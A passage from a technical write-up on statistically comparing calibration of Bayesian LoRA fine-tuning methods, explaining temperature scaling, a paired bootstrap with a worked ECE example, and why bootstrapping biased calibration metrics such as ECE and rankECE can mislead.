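| Give paired intervals over questions | Inference |
| Report each subject separately under shift | Inference |

Comparing methods at equal N shows which posterior gives better predictions from the same number of draws. Comparing them at equal computing time shows which method a user with a fixed amount of computing time should choose. In that comparison, a method whose draws take less time may use several times as many.

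Fitting a temperature to every method shows what a Bayesian method adds beyond lower confidence overall. If BLoB still has a better NLL than standard LoRA when both have fitted temperatures, averaging its predictions gives an improvement that a single temperature can't, though this may partly be higher accuracy. Each temperature should be fitted on validation questions, with the same N as in the test. All methods should have access to those questions, because a method that doesn't need a fitted temperature could be trained or tuned on them instead.

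Separate results for each subject reveal errors that cancel in a pooled score, but each is based on few questions. With four subjects, five methods and several metrics, some differences will look convincing by chance. A researcher can limit this problem by choosing one main measure in advance, such as the average NLL difference from temperature scaling, and treating the other comparisons as descriptive.

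### The paired bootstrap, step by step

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with a different set of questions by resampling the questions one has. It is paired when both methods are scored on the same resample. To compare the ECEs of two methods:

1. For each of the $n$ test questions, store each method's confidence, after averaging its draws, and whether its answer was right.
2. Compute both ECEs on the full test and subtract one from the other.
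3. Draw $n$ questions at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
4. Compute both ECEs on that resample, with the bins formed by the same rule, and subtract again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times, and sort the differences.
6. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. They form the usual 95% interval.

A five-question test is far too small for real use, but it shows the arithmetic. Method A gives every answer 90% confidence and is right on questions 1, 3 and 4. Method B gives every answer 80% confidence and is right on questions 1, 2 and 3. Each method uses only one bin, so its ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy.

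| Questions drawn | Accuracy of A | ECE of A | Accuracy of B | ECE of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (full test) | 60% | 30 | 60% | 20 | +10 |
| 2, 2, 5, 1, 4 | 40% | 50 | 60% | 20 | +30 |
| 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 80% | 10 | 60% | 20 | −10 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% | 10 | 80% | 0 | +10 |

The difference changes sign in the third row, so five questions can't establish which method has the lower ECE.

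Testing both methods on the same questions matters because two versions of the same model usually succeed and fail on the same ones. Suppose both methods have about 80% accuracy on 500 questions and are overconfident in every bin, and that on 10% of the questions one method is right and the other is wrong. The standard deviation of the ECE difference is then about √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. It would be 2.5 points with a separate set of questions for each method. Even with paired questions, the 95% interval is about ±2.8 points, which is wider than many published differences.

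Resampling questions leaves out the variation from training runs and weight draws. A researcher who has stored several sets of draws can also pick one at random in each repetition, and can do the same with several training runs, though four runs give only a rough idea of the variation between runs.

### Why bootstrapping a biased statistic needs care

Roelofs and colleagues point out that resampling can estimate the variance of a calibration measure but not its bias. For ECE, the bootstrap can make the bias worse. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the gaps between its confidence and accuracy on a test set arise only by chance. The bootstrap keeps these gaps and adds more random error to them. This doubles their variance, so the average ECE over the resamples is about √2 times the ECE expected on the original test set.

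In a hypothetical comparison, models C and D answer the same 500 questions, each with about 80% accuracy. Model C is perfectly calibrated, with 12 equally filled bins, and model D is 6 points overconfident at a single confidence level.

| ECE in points | True value | Expected on the test | Average over resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| D | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| D minus C | +6 | +1.1 | −0.9 |

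The bootstrap differences centre on −0.9, which has the wrong sign, since C is much better calibrated. One common correction treats the drop of 2.0 from +1.1 to −0.9 as an estimate of the bias and adds it to +1.1. This gives 3.1, about half the true difference.

Duplicates in a resample also cause problems for the corrected estimators. For the debiased estimator, the extra variance cancels the correction, so the average over resamples is about the same as the uncorrected squared error. For rankECE, copies of the same answer become neighbours, and the product of two identical residuals is never negative. About 37% of a resample is repeated copies. For a calibrated model at 80% confidence, they raise the average rankECE from zero to about 0.06, the square of a 24-point error. For V-ECE, copies of one answer can land both in the folds used to fit $g$ and in the fold used to test it.

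Bootstrapping is safer for quantities that are plain averages over questions, such as NLL, the Brier score and signed calibration error. V-ECE can be treated almost the same way by fitting $g$ once and resampling the value recorded for each answer, although this ignores the uncertainty in $g$. For rankECE, researchers can draw random halves of the test without replacement, which avoids duplicates. For a plain average, the spread of the half-test results matches the standard error of the full test. For ordinary ECE, a simulation is more informative than an interval. The simulation marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, computes the ECE and repeats this many times. If the reported ECE falls within the usual range of the simulated values, the test gives no evidence that the model is miscalibrated.
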